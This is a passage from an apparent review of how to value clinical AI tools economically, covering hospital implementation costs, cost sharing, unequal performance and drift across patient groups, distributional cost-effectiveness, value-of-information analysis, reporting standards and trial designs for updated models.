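The third evaluation is the lung cancer study by Ziegelmayer and colleagues, which calculated that the AI could cost up to $68 per patient and still save money, and up to $1,240 and still be good value. This threshold analysis is useful because the limits apply to the AI's total cost, so leaving out a cost category does not make them wrong. But whether a particular hospital would stay below them depends on how many patients it scans. If the Spanish hospital's figures are taken as dollars and the installation cost is spread over five years at 3.5%, the AI would cost about $144,000 a year before any licence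 fee. A hospital would then need about 2,100 first scans a year to stay under $68 per patient, but only about 116 to stay under $1,240.

The higher limit also depends on who pays. Most of the $1,240 is the value that the payer places on better health, and a hospital receives no money for that. If the payer reimburses only the licence, a tool can be good value for the health system and still lose money for the hospital that installs it.

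Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE take account of the work of buying, connecting and securing AI and keeping it approved, and they warn that this work varies a lot between sites. They count this among the proposals that NICE would find hardest to adopt. They also want economic models to include recurring costs such as monitoring, and they think NICE could ask for this much sooner.

### What hospitals report spending

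Few measured hospital cost figures exist, and each covers only part of the total cost. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) charted 275 publications and found formal economic evaluations in only four, and little attention to monitoring after launch. Its screening kept only a small part of the literature, so the four are not a full count.

| Tool | Cost at the start | Running cost | Not included |
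| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis warnings, Spain | €200,000 | €100,000 a year | Staff training, licence |
| Detecting complications of heart and vessel procedures | €20,000–30,000 | €10,000 a year | Full connection to patient records |
| Searching patient records, Duke | Not reported | $130,898 in model fees over 11 months | Engineers, reviewers, training |
| AI scribe at an American academic health system | Not reported | A ten-person team, with no sum given | Everything else |

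The second row comes from *Development of an artificial intelligence algorithm for automated detection*, which gives only rough totals. Its tool registers complications after they occur, and the team still hopes to build it into the patient record, so its low cost partly reflects a simpler job. None of the four gives the separate costs for validation, integration and monitoring that an analyst would need.

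The most detailed figures come from Duke. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, describe Scout, a tool that uses language models to answer clinicians' questions about a patient's record. Its model fees averaged about $1.70 per task. The median fee fell from $1.35 in February to $0.27 in early August, and later to $0.09, partly because Duke stopped letting users search a patient's entire history at once. The median cost was $1.51 for a search without a time limit and $0.13 for one limited to 30 days.

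The total bill rose even though each task became cheaper. Estimated weekly fees went from $4,025 just before Duke opened Scout to all its doctors in July to a peak of $11,926 three weeks later. An evaluation that assumed a fixed number of tasks would have predicted a saving from the falling price per task. These estimates use prices from late 2025 and early 2026. The models' prices have since dropped by more than 70%, so the current bill may be much lower.

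The fees exclude most of the work. Duke's security office spent four months reviewing Scout and found several problems that the team had to fix, including activity logs that nobody could verify independently. Clinicians also discovered that the model sometimes added up medication doses incorrectly, in a way that only people familiar with clinical notes would notice. Every user takes a course of about 11 minutes, and 3,258 people had completed it by late September, which adds up to nearly 600 hours. At $2 a minute, the price of a doctor's time in the scribe example, the course cost about $72,000, or more than half the model fees for the whole 11 months. (The real figure is probably lower, since some of the users are not doctors.)

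*Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes similar cases. The scribe in the table was available to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent extra cost per user, but ten people handled its installation, training and support. If each cost $100,000 a year, they would add about $400 a year per clinician, a sixth of the invented $2,400 licence in the scribe example. Hospitals that run models on their own machines avoid usage fees, but one case required servers costing more than $200,000 and staff with salaries above $100,000.

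Natarajan and colleagues also note that usage prices are hard to forecast because vendors define the units. Many vendors charge per token, a fragment of text, and divide text into tokens differently. The same Spanish text used 1.57 times as many tokens as its English version under one of OpenAI's methods and 1.33 times as many under another, so a hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients may pay more for the same work. In return for a low price, a hospital may also give the vendor rights to use its data, which the invoice would not show. Removing a product also has a cost if staff have built their routines around it, so a hospital may keep it even when a better or cheaper one exists.

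Using the Spanish hospital's figures, taken as dollars, the example clinic's net benefit would be about $1.77m rather than $0.87m. Installation would cost $200,000 instead of $500,000, and the $100,000 a year would cover retraining as well as monitoring. The example's costs may therefore be too high, but with so few published figures it is hard to say by how much.

### Sharing the costs

Vendors and hospital managers can reply that a single tool should not bear all these costs, because a server, a security review or a connection to the patient record can serve many tools, and the cost per use falls as tools are added. Duke saw some of this benefit when clinicians found the error with medication doses in one task and the team added the correction to Scout's general instructions, which extended it to every user.

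Suppose half of the example clinic's $1.0m for integration, monitoring and governance is for things that other tools can share.

| Tools sharing the costs | Cost to the example tool | Net benefit over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.0m | $0.87m |
| 2 | $0.75m | $1.12m |
| 5 | $0.6m | $1.27m |
| 10 | $0.55m | $1.32m |

Most of the gain from sharing costs comes from the first few tools, and the net benefit can never exceed $1.37m because half of the cost belongs to this tool alone. Each tool needs its own validation and its own checks for drift. Callahan and colleagues report that Stanford's team could complete one assessment a month and aimed to launch three to five projects a year, so there is limited governance capacity to share. At Duke, users had saved 752 tasks for reuse, but only two had passed the full approval process. A saved task needs at least 30 test runs before a group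 of 6 to 20 people can use it, so bringing all 752 to that level would require checking more than 22,000 results.

Sharing costs between hospitals works less well than sharing them within one, because each hospital has its own scanners, records and patients. Every new site would have to check a tool's cut-off, as the London breast screening services did. Costs fall if several sites use the same record system and one team monitors them all, which is also the best hope for small hospitals.

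Sharing a platform among several tools can also hide a loss. Suppose a hospital spends $500,000 on a platform and then considers four tools, each with a net benefit of $100,000 before any share of that cost. If an analyst treats the platform as already paid for, all four tools look worth buying. Their combined net benefit is $400,000, which is $100,000 less than the platform cost. Adding the tools is still the right choice once the hospital has spent the money, but an evaluation done before the platform was built should have assessed the platform and all four tools together.

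## Unequal benefits and costs

The calculations so far used the same sensitivity for all the clinic's patients, but a tool's accuracy can differ by sex, race, age or income. Suppose the example clinic sees 8,000 patients a year from group A and 2,000 from group B, with the disease equally common in both. The tool finds 82% of ill patients in group A and 72% in group B, an average of 80% across the clinic. Usual care finds 70% in each group. Of the 100 extra cases found each year, 96 are in group A and 4 in group B. After licence costs, the tool's overall value of $600,000 a year combines a gain of $640,000 for group A with a loss of $40,000 for group B, a fifth of the patients.

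Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose calculating each group's net benefit in this way. An accuracy gap alone is a poor guide to which group benefits more. If usual care found only 55% of group B's cases, group B would gain 17 points from the tool and group A 12, although the tool would still be less accurate for group B.

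### Accuracy and drift by group

Some measured gaps in performance between groups are large. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a scoping review, describes asthma prediction models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off ones. This was partly because 41% of the poorer children had relevant records missing, compared with 24% of the others. But the same review includes a model of patients' social risks that performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

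A performance gap between groups can also open after a model's launch. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations on American veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter until 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy and specificity fell for both Black and White patients, but fell further for Black patients, who would therefore have had a growing share of false alarms. The team also tested a version of each model that they recalibrated whenever an automatic monitor detected worsening calibration. For pneumonia, this improved accuracy in both groups but did not close the gap.

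The results by sex were mixed. The accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three original models. Recalibration brought it almost back to its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and did nothing for pneumonia. In the pneumonia model the calibration gap narrowed, but only because the predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady. A hospital that watched only the gap would have taken this for progress. (The team never refitted a model, so the study can't show whether full retraining would have done better.)

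An average can hide such drift. If the example tool starts at 80% in both groups and then loses 1.5 points a year in group A and 4 points a year in group B, its average falls by two points a year, as in the earlier drift calculation.

| Year | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Average | Extra cases, group A | Extra cases, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
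| 2 | 78.5% | 76% | 78% | 68 | 12 |
| 3 | 77% | 72% | 76% | 56 | 4 |
| 4 | 75.5% | 68% | 74% | 44 | −4 |
| 5 | 74% | 64% | 72% | 32 | −12 |

The five-year net benefit is still $1.0m, but group A gains $1.2m and group B loses $0.2m. From the fourth year, the tool finds fewer of group B's cases than usual care would, although its average detection rate across both groups stays above that of usual care for all five years.

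### Updates that raise the average

The clearest evidence that an update can harm a subgroup comes from a simulation by Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, which used 78,475 emergency department visits to one American hospital. The models predicted, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital would admit, and flagged the 20% at highest risk. One updated version was retrained on the old inputs. The other also received laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by the three-hour mark.

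| Admitted patients flagged | Retrained on old inputs | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with separate cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Those without results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The update caught more patients overall, but it nearly stopped flagging patients who had not yet been tested, mainly because the model had learned to treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. That was right on average, and the predicted risks for untested patients moved closer to their actual risks. Even so, patients with test results displaced untested patients from the list. This happened in every group the team checked. Among untested patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the share caught fell from 6.3% to 0.7%. A repeat on 100,000 visits to a second hospital gave a similar result, with a fall from 22.6% to 4.9%.

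For every untested patient the update stopped flagging, it flagged about three more admitted patients who had results. An evaluation that valued these alerts equally would approve the update. That would be a mistake only if an alert for an untested patient is worth more than about three times as much, which is possible because staff already have the laboratory results for the others. Siddappa and colleagues did not measure health outcomes, so we don't know whether it is. The question matters less with their remedy, which sets separate cut-offs for patients with and without results. This restored the catch rate with almost no loss in overall performance, although the rate for Black patients without results at the first hospital was still slightly lower than after plain retraining (11.7% against 14.2%).

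The choice of training data matters too. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of updating a model that predicts weeks of dangerously high blood sugar. The study used about 11,300 weekly records from clinical trials, not hospital records, covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. It split the data into six batches by date and retrained as each batch arrived. The gaps below are differences in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

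| Retraining data | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by household income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data beat no retraining in every column here, but it had a larger difference in AUROC by caregiver's education, at 0.10 against 0.07. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps, but in their own averages that method had the smallest gap by sex. Predictions reversed frequently between versions for 5.4% of lower-income patients, against 3.6% of others. An AUROC of 0.65 is weak, so these figures are better evidence that updates can have uneven effects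 than of how large the effects would be in a good product.

Hospitals will struggle to detect changes in a tool's performance for one patient group from their own data. If a small hospital sees 50 ill patients from that group each year and the tool's true sensitivity for them is 80%, chance alone can move the measured figure by 11 points either way. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare an updated model with its frozen original on the same patients. They say that anyone who claims an update reduced a disparity should justify the statistical method, set a decision margin in advance and report each group's performance.

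### What unequal performance costs

The first cost is lost health. If the example tool found 82% of cases in group B, as it does in group A, it would find 20 more cases a year, worth 6 QALYs. After subtracting treatment costs, those QALYs are worth $200,000 a year, or $1.0m over five years, and an ordinary evaluation would justify spending up to that much to close the gap.

The second cost is the data and specialist time needed to close the gap. Measuring the tool's sensitivity in group B to within two percentage points takes about 15,400 people and $310,000, the same as revalidating it for the whole clinic. The clinic sees only 2,000 people from group B a year, so collecting enough data would take almost eight years unless partners contributed some.

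Adding data from other hospitals may not make a model more accurate for a particular group of patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive care models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another, across 12 American hospitals. For Black patients, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average with the best added source and by 0.6 with the median source, but fell by 4.1 with the worst. Choosing the source with the most patients from the group, or the one most similar to the target hospital, didn't reliably help. Accuracy tracked how closely the model's predicted rate of the outcome in the group matched the true rate.

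Tan and colleagues recommend combining careful data selection with recalibration, though in their averages recalibration worsened both the best and the worst results for Black patients. A budget for "representative data" should therefore include the cost of testing several sources and discarding some.

The third cost is what a poorer or smaller provider has to give up to run the tool at all.

### The example tool in a small hospital

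In the static evaluation, a hospital with 2,500 patients a year appears to gain $60 per patient, or $0.75m over five years. With two retrainings and a 5% holdout set, each patient contributes $49.40 before fixed costs, or about $0.62m in total. The fixed costs are still $1.6m, so the hospital loses about $0.98m. Its patients would gain about 33 QALYs from the tool, but the money spent on licences, treatment and upkeep could have bought about 52 QALYs elsewhere at the payer's threshold.

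The hospital could cut its loss to about $0.75m by retraining the model at most once and not using a holdout set. If it never retrained, it would find 75 extra cases over five years, compared with 115 if it retrained twice. So even if every manager chooses sensibly, patients at small hospitals are likely to get an older model than patients at large ones.

Shared services change the result, depending on what the hospitals can share.

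| Arrangement | Fixed costs per hospital | Net benefit over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital works alone | $1.6m | −$0.98m |
| Four hospitals share monitoring, governance and retraining | $0.78m | −$0.16m |
| Ten hospitals share the same items | $0.61m | $0.01m |
| Four hospitals share them, and a common record system halves integration costs | $0.53m | $0.09m |
| Four hospitals share everything | $0.4m | $0.22m |

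The obstacle is the cost of integration. If each hospital pays the full $500,000 for it, sharing the other costs among ten hospitals only lets them break even. A regional service that halves the integration cost helps a small hospital more than six extra partners would.

### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Ordinary net benefit gives every QALY the same value, whoever receives it. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) tracks who gains and who loses. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, divide it into two stages. The analyst first models how each option distributes health between social groups, then judges the distributions by both total health and inequality.

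The analyst starts from each group's existing health. *Synthesized economic evidence on the cost-effectiveness of screening familial hypercholesterolemia*, a study of screening for inherited high cholesterol, uses a quality-adjusted life expectancy at birth of 63.2 years for the most deprived fifth of people and 75.0 years for the least deprived fifth. Suppose group B has the lower figure and group A the higher.

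In the example tool's first year, group A gains 28.8 QALYs from 96 extra cases, and group B gains 1.2 QALYs from 4.

The analyst then subtracts the health forgone elsewhere. The tool adds $900,000 a year to spending, which would buy 18 QALYs at $50,000 each. Group B makes up 20% of the patients but, in this example, bears 30% of the loss because it uses more of the services that the payer cuts.

The clinic could also buy a corrected version that finds 82% of cases in both groups, for an extra $300,000 a year.

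| QALYs a year | Group A: gained | Group A: forgone | Group A: net | Group B: gained | Group B: forgone | Group B: net | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool as it is | 28.8 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | −4.2 | 12.0 |
| Corrected tool | 28.8 | 18.2 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | −0.6 | 10.0 |

The uncorrected tool produces the most total health, but it leaves the poorer group worse off than having no tool. The corrected version produces 2 fewer QALYs in total but almost removes that harm.

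To weigh total health against its distribution, analysts often use the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level of health that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it:

EDE = [average of *h*^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

Here *h* is a person's health and ε is inequality aversion, the strength of society's preference for equal health. When ε = 0, only total health matters. For small changes, the formula gives a QALY in group B a weight of (75.0/63.2)^ε relative to one in group A. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* estimates ε at 10.95, which makes the weight about 6.5. With this weight, the corrected tool scores 10.6 − 0.6 × 6.5 = 6.7, and the uncorrected tool scores −11.1, which is worse than usual care.

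That is a strong preference, and the result depends on it. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports that earlier literature suggested values of ε from 0.5 to 3.0 for the United States, which put the weight between 1.1 and 1.7. Because the right value is so uncertain, *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results* proposes reporting the lowest ε at which the fairer option is preferred. This threshold is about 2.6 for the corrected tool, so an English analyst would easily choose the tool, but an American analyst would choose it only with a value near the top of the US range. The result also depends on the guess about who bears the forgone health. If group B bore only its 20% share, the corrected tool would leave the group 2 QALYs better off.

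As an example, Asaria and colleagues compared two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Universal reminders produced more total health, while reminders targeted at deprived areas reduced inequality. The targeted reminders ranked higher when ε exceeded 8, as it does in the English estimate.

*Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found 28 distributional cost-effectiveness analyses (DCEAs) up to August 2025. There seems to be no published DCEA of a clinical AI tool. The nearest may be *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations* (Stanimirovic, Francis and colleagues, 2025), a protocol without results for a kind of screening that AI tools already do. Ordinary evaluations don't make up for this, since Gao and colleagues found that the 40 they reviewed often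 under-reported equity and subgroup differences. Hill and colleagues suggest that NICE require manufacturers to disclose subgroup performance, and count this among the changes it could make soonest.

### Where there is no specialist

Evaluations that leave out equity can also understate an AI tool's value, because AI can serve people who have no specialist nearby. El Arab and Al Moosa list several examples. In rural China, AI screening for diabetic eye disease cost about $1,108 per QALY and was more effective and cheaper than screening by eye doctors. At a tuberculosis clinic in Karachi, using AI to read chest X-rays and decide who needed a laboratory test cost about $40 for each year of healthy life saved. A Norwegian pilot with 33 minority women cut the cost of an eye check from about $273 to $131, though it was too small to show much else.

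Suppose a remote hospital with 2,500 patients a year has few specialists, and usual care there finds 40% of cases. The example tool finds 72% there, which is less than it finds elsewhere, but it still adds 80 cases a year and is worth $700,000 a year after licences. An evaluation that assumed the national 70% for usual care would count only 5 extra cases a year and a loss of $50,000. If the usual $1.6m of fixed costs keeps the tool at 72%, the five-year net benefit is $1.9m, before giving any extra weight to these patients because they start with worse health.

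Patients benefit only if the tool reaches them and they then get treatment. Roadevin and Hill point out in *AI Interventions in Cancer Screening* that AI's benefits go mostly to people who already attend screening. The remote hospital's $1.9m gain becomes a $0.7m loss if only 35 of every 100 patients the tool correctly flags are treated, the rate Wang and colleagues assumed for diabetic eye disease in China.

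## Evaluation designs that allow for change

Drift, updates, clinicians' habits and fixed costs can all go into one calculation if the analyst works out each year's net benefit separately and then adds up the years. For a screening tool like the example:

Net benefit = −*K* + sum over years *t* of [*N*ₜ × *p*ₜ × (*S*ₜ − *U*ₜ) × *a*ₜ × *V* − *N*ₜ × *f*ₜ − *M*ₜ − *c* × *d*ₜ] / (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example tool | Where the figure can come from |
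| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *K* | Integration before launch | $0.5m | Quotes, other hospitals' invoices |
| *N*ₜ | Patients screened in year *t* | 10,000 | Appointment records |
| *p*ₜ | Share of them who are ill | 10% | Follow-up of a sample |
| *S*ₜ | Sensitivity with the tool | 80% in year 1 | Monitoring, accuracy studies |
| *U*ₜ | Sensitivity of usual care | 70% | Comparison sites, sessions with the tool off |
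| *a*ₜ | Share of the extra cases that get treatment | 100% | Treatment records |
| *V* | Value of treating one extra case | $10,000 | A decision tree or Markov model |
| *f*ₜ | Licence fee per patient | $40 | The contract |
| *M*ₜ | Monitoring and governance | $0.1m | Staff time |
| *c*, *d*ₜ | Price of an update; *d*ₜ is 1 in a year with an update and 0 otherwise | $0.3m | Validation budget |
| *r* | Discount rate | 0 in the sums below | The payer's rules |

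In the sum, the clinic pays *c* in the year of an update, and the new model raises *S* from the following year. Without an update, next year's sensitivity is this year's minus the drift. If specificity changes as well, the sum needs another term for the cost of the extra false alarms.

A static evaluation is the special case in which every symbol keeps its first-year value and *K*, *M* and *c* are zero. It gives the $3.0m over five years. Accounting for integration, monitoring and governance reduces this to $2.0m.

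The sum runs over calendar years, with a new group of patients entering each year, whereas the Markov model in the lung cancer evaluation followed a single group. An analyst who wants to include drift needs both the yearly sum and a Markov model, because the tool's chance of finding a case depends on the calendar year, and the Markov model supplies *V*, the value of finding it.

### Filling in the years

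For past years, the figures can come from monitoring. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish two kinds. Performance monitoring tracks the model's accuracy, alerts and input data. Clinical impact monitoring tracks patient outcomes such as deaths and length of stay. A hospital needs both because a tool can stay accurate after clinicians stop acting on it. In the formula, *S* then stays the same while *a* falls. Neither kind has a comparison group, so neither can show that the tool caused a change in patients' health.

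Evaluating future years requires forecasts. Wieman and colleagues recommend structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting experts' estimates and their uncertainty about them. They also suggest scenario analysis and model averaging, in which the analyst weights the results of several versions of a model by how plausible each version is. They call these methods potentially promising, but their conference abstract includes no worked example.

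Suppose the example clinic has paid for integration and measured a sensitivity of 80% in the first year and 78% in the second. It does not plan to retrain the model. An analyst could describe three scenarios for the remaining years.

| Sensitivity from year 3 | Sensitivity in year 5 | Extra cases in five years | Net benefit if the clinic keeps the tool | Net benefit if it can cancel after year 3 |
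| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 78% | 78% | 420 | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Falls by 2 points a year | 72% | 300 | $0.0m | $0.4m |
| Falls by 4 points a year | 66% | 180 | −$1.2m | $0.2m |

If experts gave these versions weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the average would be $0.24m for a clinic tied to a five-year contract and $0.68m for one that can cancel. The right to cancel would therefore be worth up to $0.44m, if the clinic knows by the end of the third year which version applies.

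Changing an economic model's inputs does not test assumptions about its form, such as the shape of the decline in performance. In the earlier example, an eight-point loss left a net benefit of $1.0m when it built up over five years, but −$0.2m when it came all at once in year two. Analysts should also test separate models in which usual care improves, retraining only partly restores accuracy, or a better product replaces the tool in year three.

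A probabilistic analysis that draws a new sensitivity for every year assumes that the years are independent, so good and bad years mostly cancel out. With a typical yearly variation of two points, the five-year average varies by only about 0.9 points. But drift accumulates, and a decline of two points a year lowers the five-year average by four. The analysis should therefore draw one drift rate for each run and apply it to every year of that run.

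### When a static model is good enough

A static model gives the right answer about whether to buy a tool if no plausible amount of drift would reverse the decision. Suppose the tool breaks even over *T* years when its average sensitivity is *m* points below its starting level. A steady decline of *d* points a year lowers the average by *d*(*T* − 1)/2, so the tool still pays for itself as long as

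*d* < 2*m* / (*T* − 1)

At full cost and with no retraining, the example tool can tolerate much less drift over a long horizon than over a short one.

| Years in the evaluation | Break-even margin *m* | Largest yearly decline before the tool loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 1 point |
| 30 | 4.8 points | 0.3 points |

The margin grows with the horizon because the integration cost is spread over more years, but the tolerable decline still shrinks.

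A large accuracy advantage over usual care also makes the result less likely to change if the tool's performance declines. In the remote hospital in the previous section, usual care found 40% of cases and the tool 72%. With 2,500 patients a year and $1.0m of fixed costs, the share of cases the tool found could fall by 10 percentage points a year for five years before the purchase stopped paying for itself. A static model would therefore be enough for the hospital to decide whether to buy, but not to set a fair price or plan updates, which depend on the size of the net benefit and not just on whether it is positive.

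The third case, a stable task, is the hardest to recognise in advance. Hill and colleagues give the example of a locked, locally installed tool that flags a suspected collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and think evidence about such a tool is more likely to stay valid under the usual assumptions. The diabetic eye screening AI in India supports this view, as it was still accurate after several years. But the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed also ran unchanged, and the performance of all four declined as the data reaching them got worse. Locking a model shows only that the software is stable, so an analyst needs results from at least two dates to judge whether the task is stable too.

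### What it is worth to know the drift rate

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision would improve if the decision-maker knew more before making it. Suppose the clinic believes drift is equally likely to be zero or two points a year. It keeps the tool for five years at full cost, without a holdout set, and chooses between never retraining and retraining twice at $300,000 each time.

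| Policy | No drift | Two points a year | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never retrain | $2.0m | $0.0m | $1.0m |
| Retrain twice | $1.4m | $1.0m | $1.2m |
| Choose after learning the drift rate | $2.0m | $1.0m | $1.5m |

Without further information, the clinic should retrain twice and expect $1.2m. If it knew the drift rate in advance, it would retrain twice when there was drift and never when there was none, for an average of $1.5m. Knowing the rate is therefore worth $0.3m, which is the most the clinic should pay for any study of it.

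The value depends on how uncertain the clinic is.

| Chance of two-point drift | Never retrain | Retrain twice | Choose after learning the rate | Value of knowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.80m | $1.36m | $1.90m | $0.10m |
| 37.5% | $1.25m | $1.25m | $1.63m | $0.38m |
| 50% | $1.00m | $1.20m | $1.50m | $0.30m |
| 90% | $0.20m | $1.04m | $1.10m | $0.06m |

Information is worth most at a probability of 37.5%, where the two policies tie. It is worth less at 10% or 90%, because the clinic is already fairly sure what to do. It is also worth less if the clinic has a compromise policy that does fairly well with or without drift. Retraining once, for the fourth year, would yield $1.7m without drift and $0.9m with it, an average of $1.3m, so knowing the drift rate would add only $0.2m.

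A common objection to elaborate evaluation is that it costs money, and the same method can test whether a study is worth its price. The clinic does not need to know the drift rate until the first retraining is due, at the end of the second year, so it could ask specialists to check all 10,000 people it screens in that year. At $20 each, this would cost $200,000. But with 1,000 ill patients, chance would often obscure a two-point difference, and the clinic would still sometimes choose the wrong policy. Even with only the two original policies to choose from, the study would be worth about $130,000, less than it costs. Checking half as many people would cost $100,000 and be worth about $85,000.

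So this clinic should not pay for the study alone. If ten similar clinics each checked 1,000 patients, each would spend $20,000 and get the same information, as long as the tool drifts at the same rate everywhere. A software fault would probably affect all the clinics equally, but a new scanner or a change in record-keeping at one hospital would not. Studying drift is therefore much easier to justify for a national body or a vendor than for a single hospital.

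### What evaluations and accuracy studies should report

Analysts cannot model change from year to year if the original studies omit the necessary details, and two groups have proposed reporting standards. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence* (Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) describes CHEERS-AI, which a group led by NICE staff developed from the 28-item CHEERS 2022 checklist. It keeps the 28 items, adds AI-specific detail to eight of them and introduces ten new ones. The group chose the additions through three rounds of surveys, with 58 experts in the first round and 31 in the last.

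Several of the additions in CHEERS-AI concern the problems described above. Analysts who follow them state which version of the tool they evaluated and whether it is locked or adaptive. They report the costs of implementation and maintenance as well as the purchase price, and describe how the patients in the training data differ from those in the studies of the tool's effect. They also explain how features of the AI add to the uncertainty of the result.

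Two of the new items cover change over time, but only for tools that learn. Analysts use them to report how they measured the learning and what they assumed about it in the model. Elvidge and colleagues say that learning may make a tool more effective, but that nobody had yet observed such learning in health care. An analyst evaluating a locked tool can leave both items blank, even though the tool can still lose accuracy. The analyst could report this drift under the general item on uncertainty, but only if they thought of it.

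Five members of the group tried the CHEERS-AI checklist on nine published evaluations and found five items that none of the nine had reported adequately. They saw this as a weakness of the evaluations and made no substantive changes to the checklist. They tested it only as a tool for reviewers, so the trial does not show whether it leads analysts to do better work. A reporting standard can also only reveal that an analyst held accuracy constant, and does not provide the data needed to let accuracy vary.

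Xie and colleagues try to improve the data at an earlier step, in studies of diagnostic accuracy. In January 2026 they proposed adding eight items to STARD 2015, the 30-item standard for reporting those studies. They chose the items by looking for information that economic evaluations of tests had lacked, and found 25 relevant reports from 2012 to 2025. In one, on diagnosing asthma, the analysts had to ask experts how many years it takes to discover and correct a wrong diagnosis, because no accuracy study had recorded it.

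In one of the eight items, they request that studies of AI tests report performance over time or discuss the lack of such data. In another, they request that researchers describe the resources the test uses, since analysts often rely on the manufacturer's list price and leave out equipment, staff and licences. Xie and colleagues give the example of an AI-based test for brain tumours whose main economic analysis left out the cost of buying and equipping the platform. Including it would have made the test substantially more expensive.

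These suggestions come from four researchers and have no official status. A team could also easily satisfy the item on performance over time by writing one sentence about the missing data. The item would still help analysts distinguish tools tested at several dates from those tested only once.

### Trials that keep up with new versions

Even complete accuracy data do not show whether patients benefit from a new version of a model. A randomised trial can, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the trial ends. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE that reuses patient data from the trial of the previous version.

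It works for models that flag high-risk patients for some extra care. In the form that they develop in most detail, researchers run the model, enrol the patients it flags and randomly assign them to the extra care or to usual care. When a new version arrives, they run it on the records of the old trial. Patients flagged by both versions would have received the same care under either, so their results count towards the new trial. The researchers then recruit mainly patients whom only the new version flags. If *q* is the share of the new version's flagged patients whom the old version also flagged, then

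Effect of the extra care = *q* × (effect in patients flagged by both) + (1 − *q*) × (effect in patients flagged only by the new version)

If both trials are the same size and both versions flag equally many patients, the new trial needs (1 − *q*) times the usual number of recruits. This ranges from none if the versions are identical to the full number if they never flag the same patient.

To see how much versions agree in practice, Nercessian and colleagues compared the 5% of patients with the highest scores under pairs of models.

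| Use | Difference between the old and new model | Overlap *q* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis in intensive care | The new one also uses fixed details such as age and sex | 64.8% |
| Heart attacks and similar events, from heart tracings | Different type of model | 49.6% |
| Breast cancer risk, from mammograms | An earlier and a later model by the same team | 46.6% |
| Breast cancer risk, from mammograms | The old one estimated breast density, not cancer risk | 2.5% |

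They then simulated a trial that offers MRI scans to women flagged by a breast cancer model. A conventional trial would need 20,392 women, 4,079 of whom would have an MRI. With an overlap of 46.6% and a finished trial of the previous model, researchers could reuse data from 9,503 women and recruit only the other 10,889. At $1,500 a scan, this would save about $2.85m, but the 2,178 new scans would still cost about $3.3m, before any other trial expenses. That may be reasonable for a product used in hundreds of hospitals, but not for the example clinic, whose tool brings at most $2.0m over five years.

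The reuse is valid only if a patient in the old trial would have had the same care and the same outcome in the new one. The researchers therefore have to check that the two trials have similar patients and disease rates, define outcomes identically, offer the same care after a flag and measure the model's inputs the same way, and that clinicians follow the model to the same extent in both. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. If more high-risk women take it now than during the old trial, fewer of them will develop cancer, and the old results will no longer apply.

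This limits the design most when hospitals most need it, because they often retrain a model after their patients, scanners or treatments have changed, and those changes make the old trial's data unsafe to reuse. BRIDGE is better suited to a developer who improves a model while the setting stays stable. The detailed version also measures the benefit only for patients whom the new model flags. It leaves out those whom only the old model flagged, such as the untested emergency patients who nearly disappeared from the list after an update added laboratory results.

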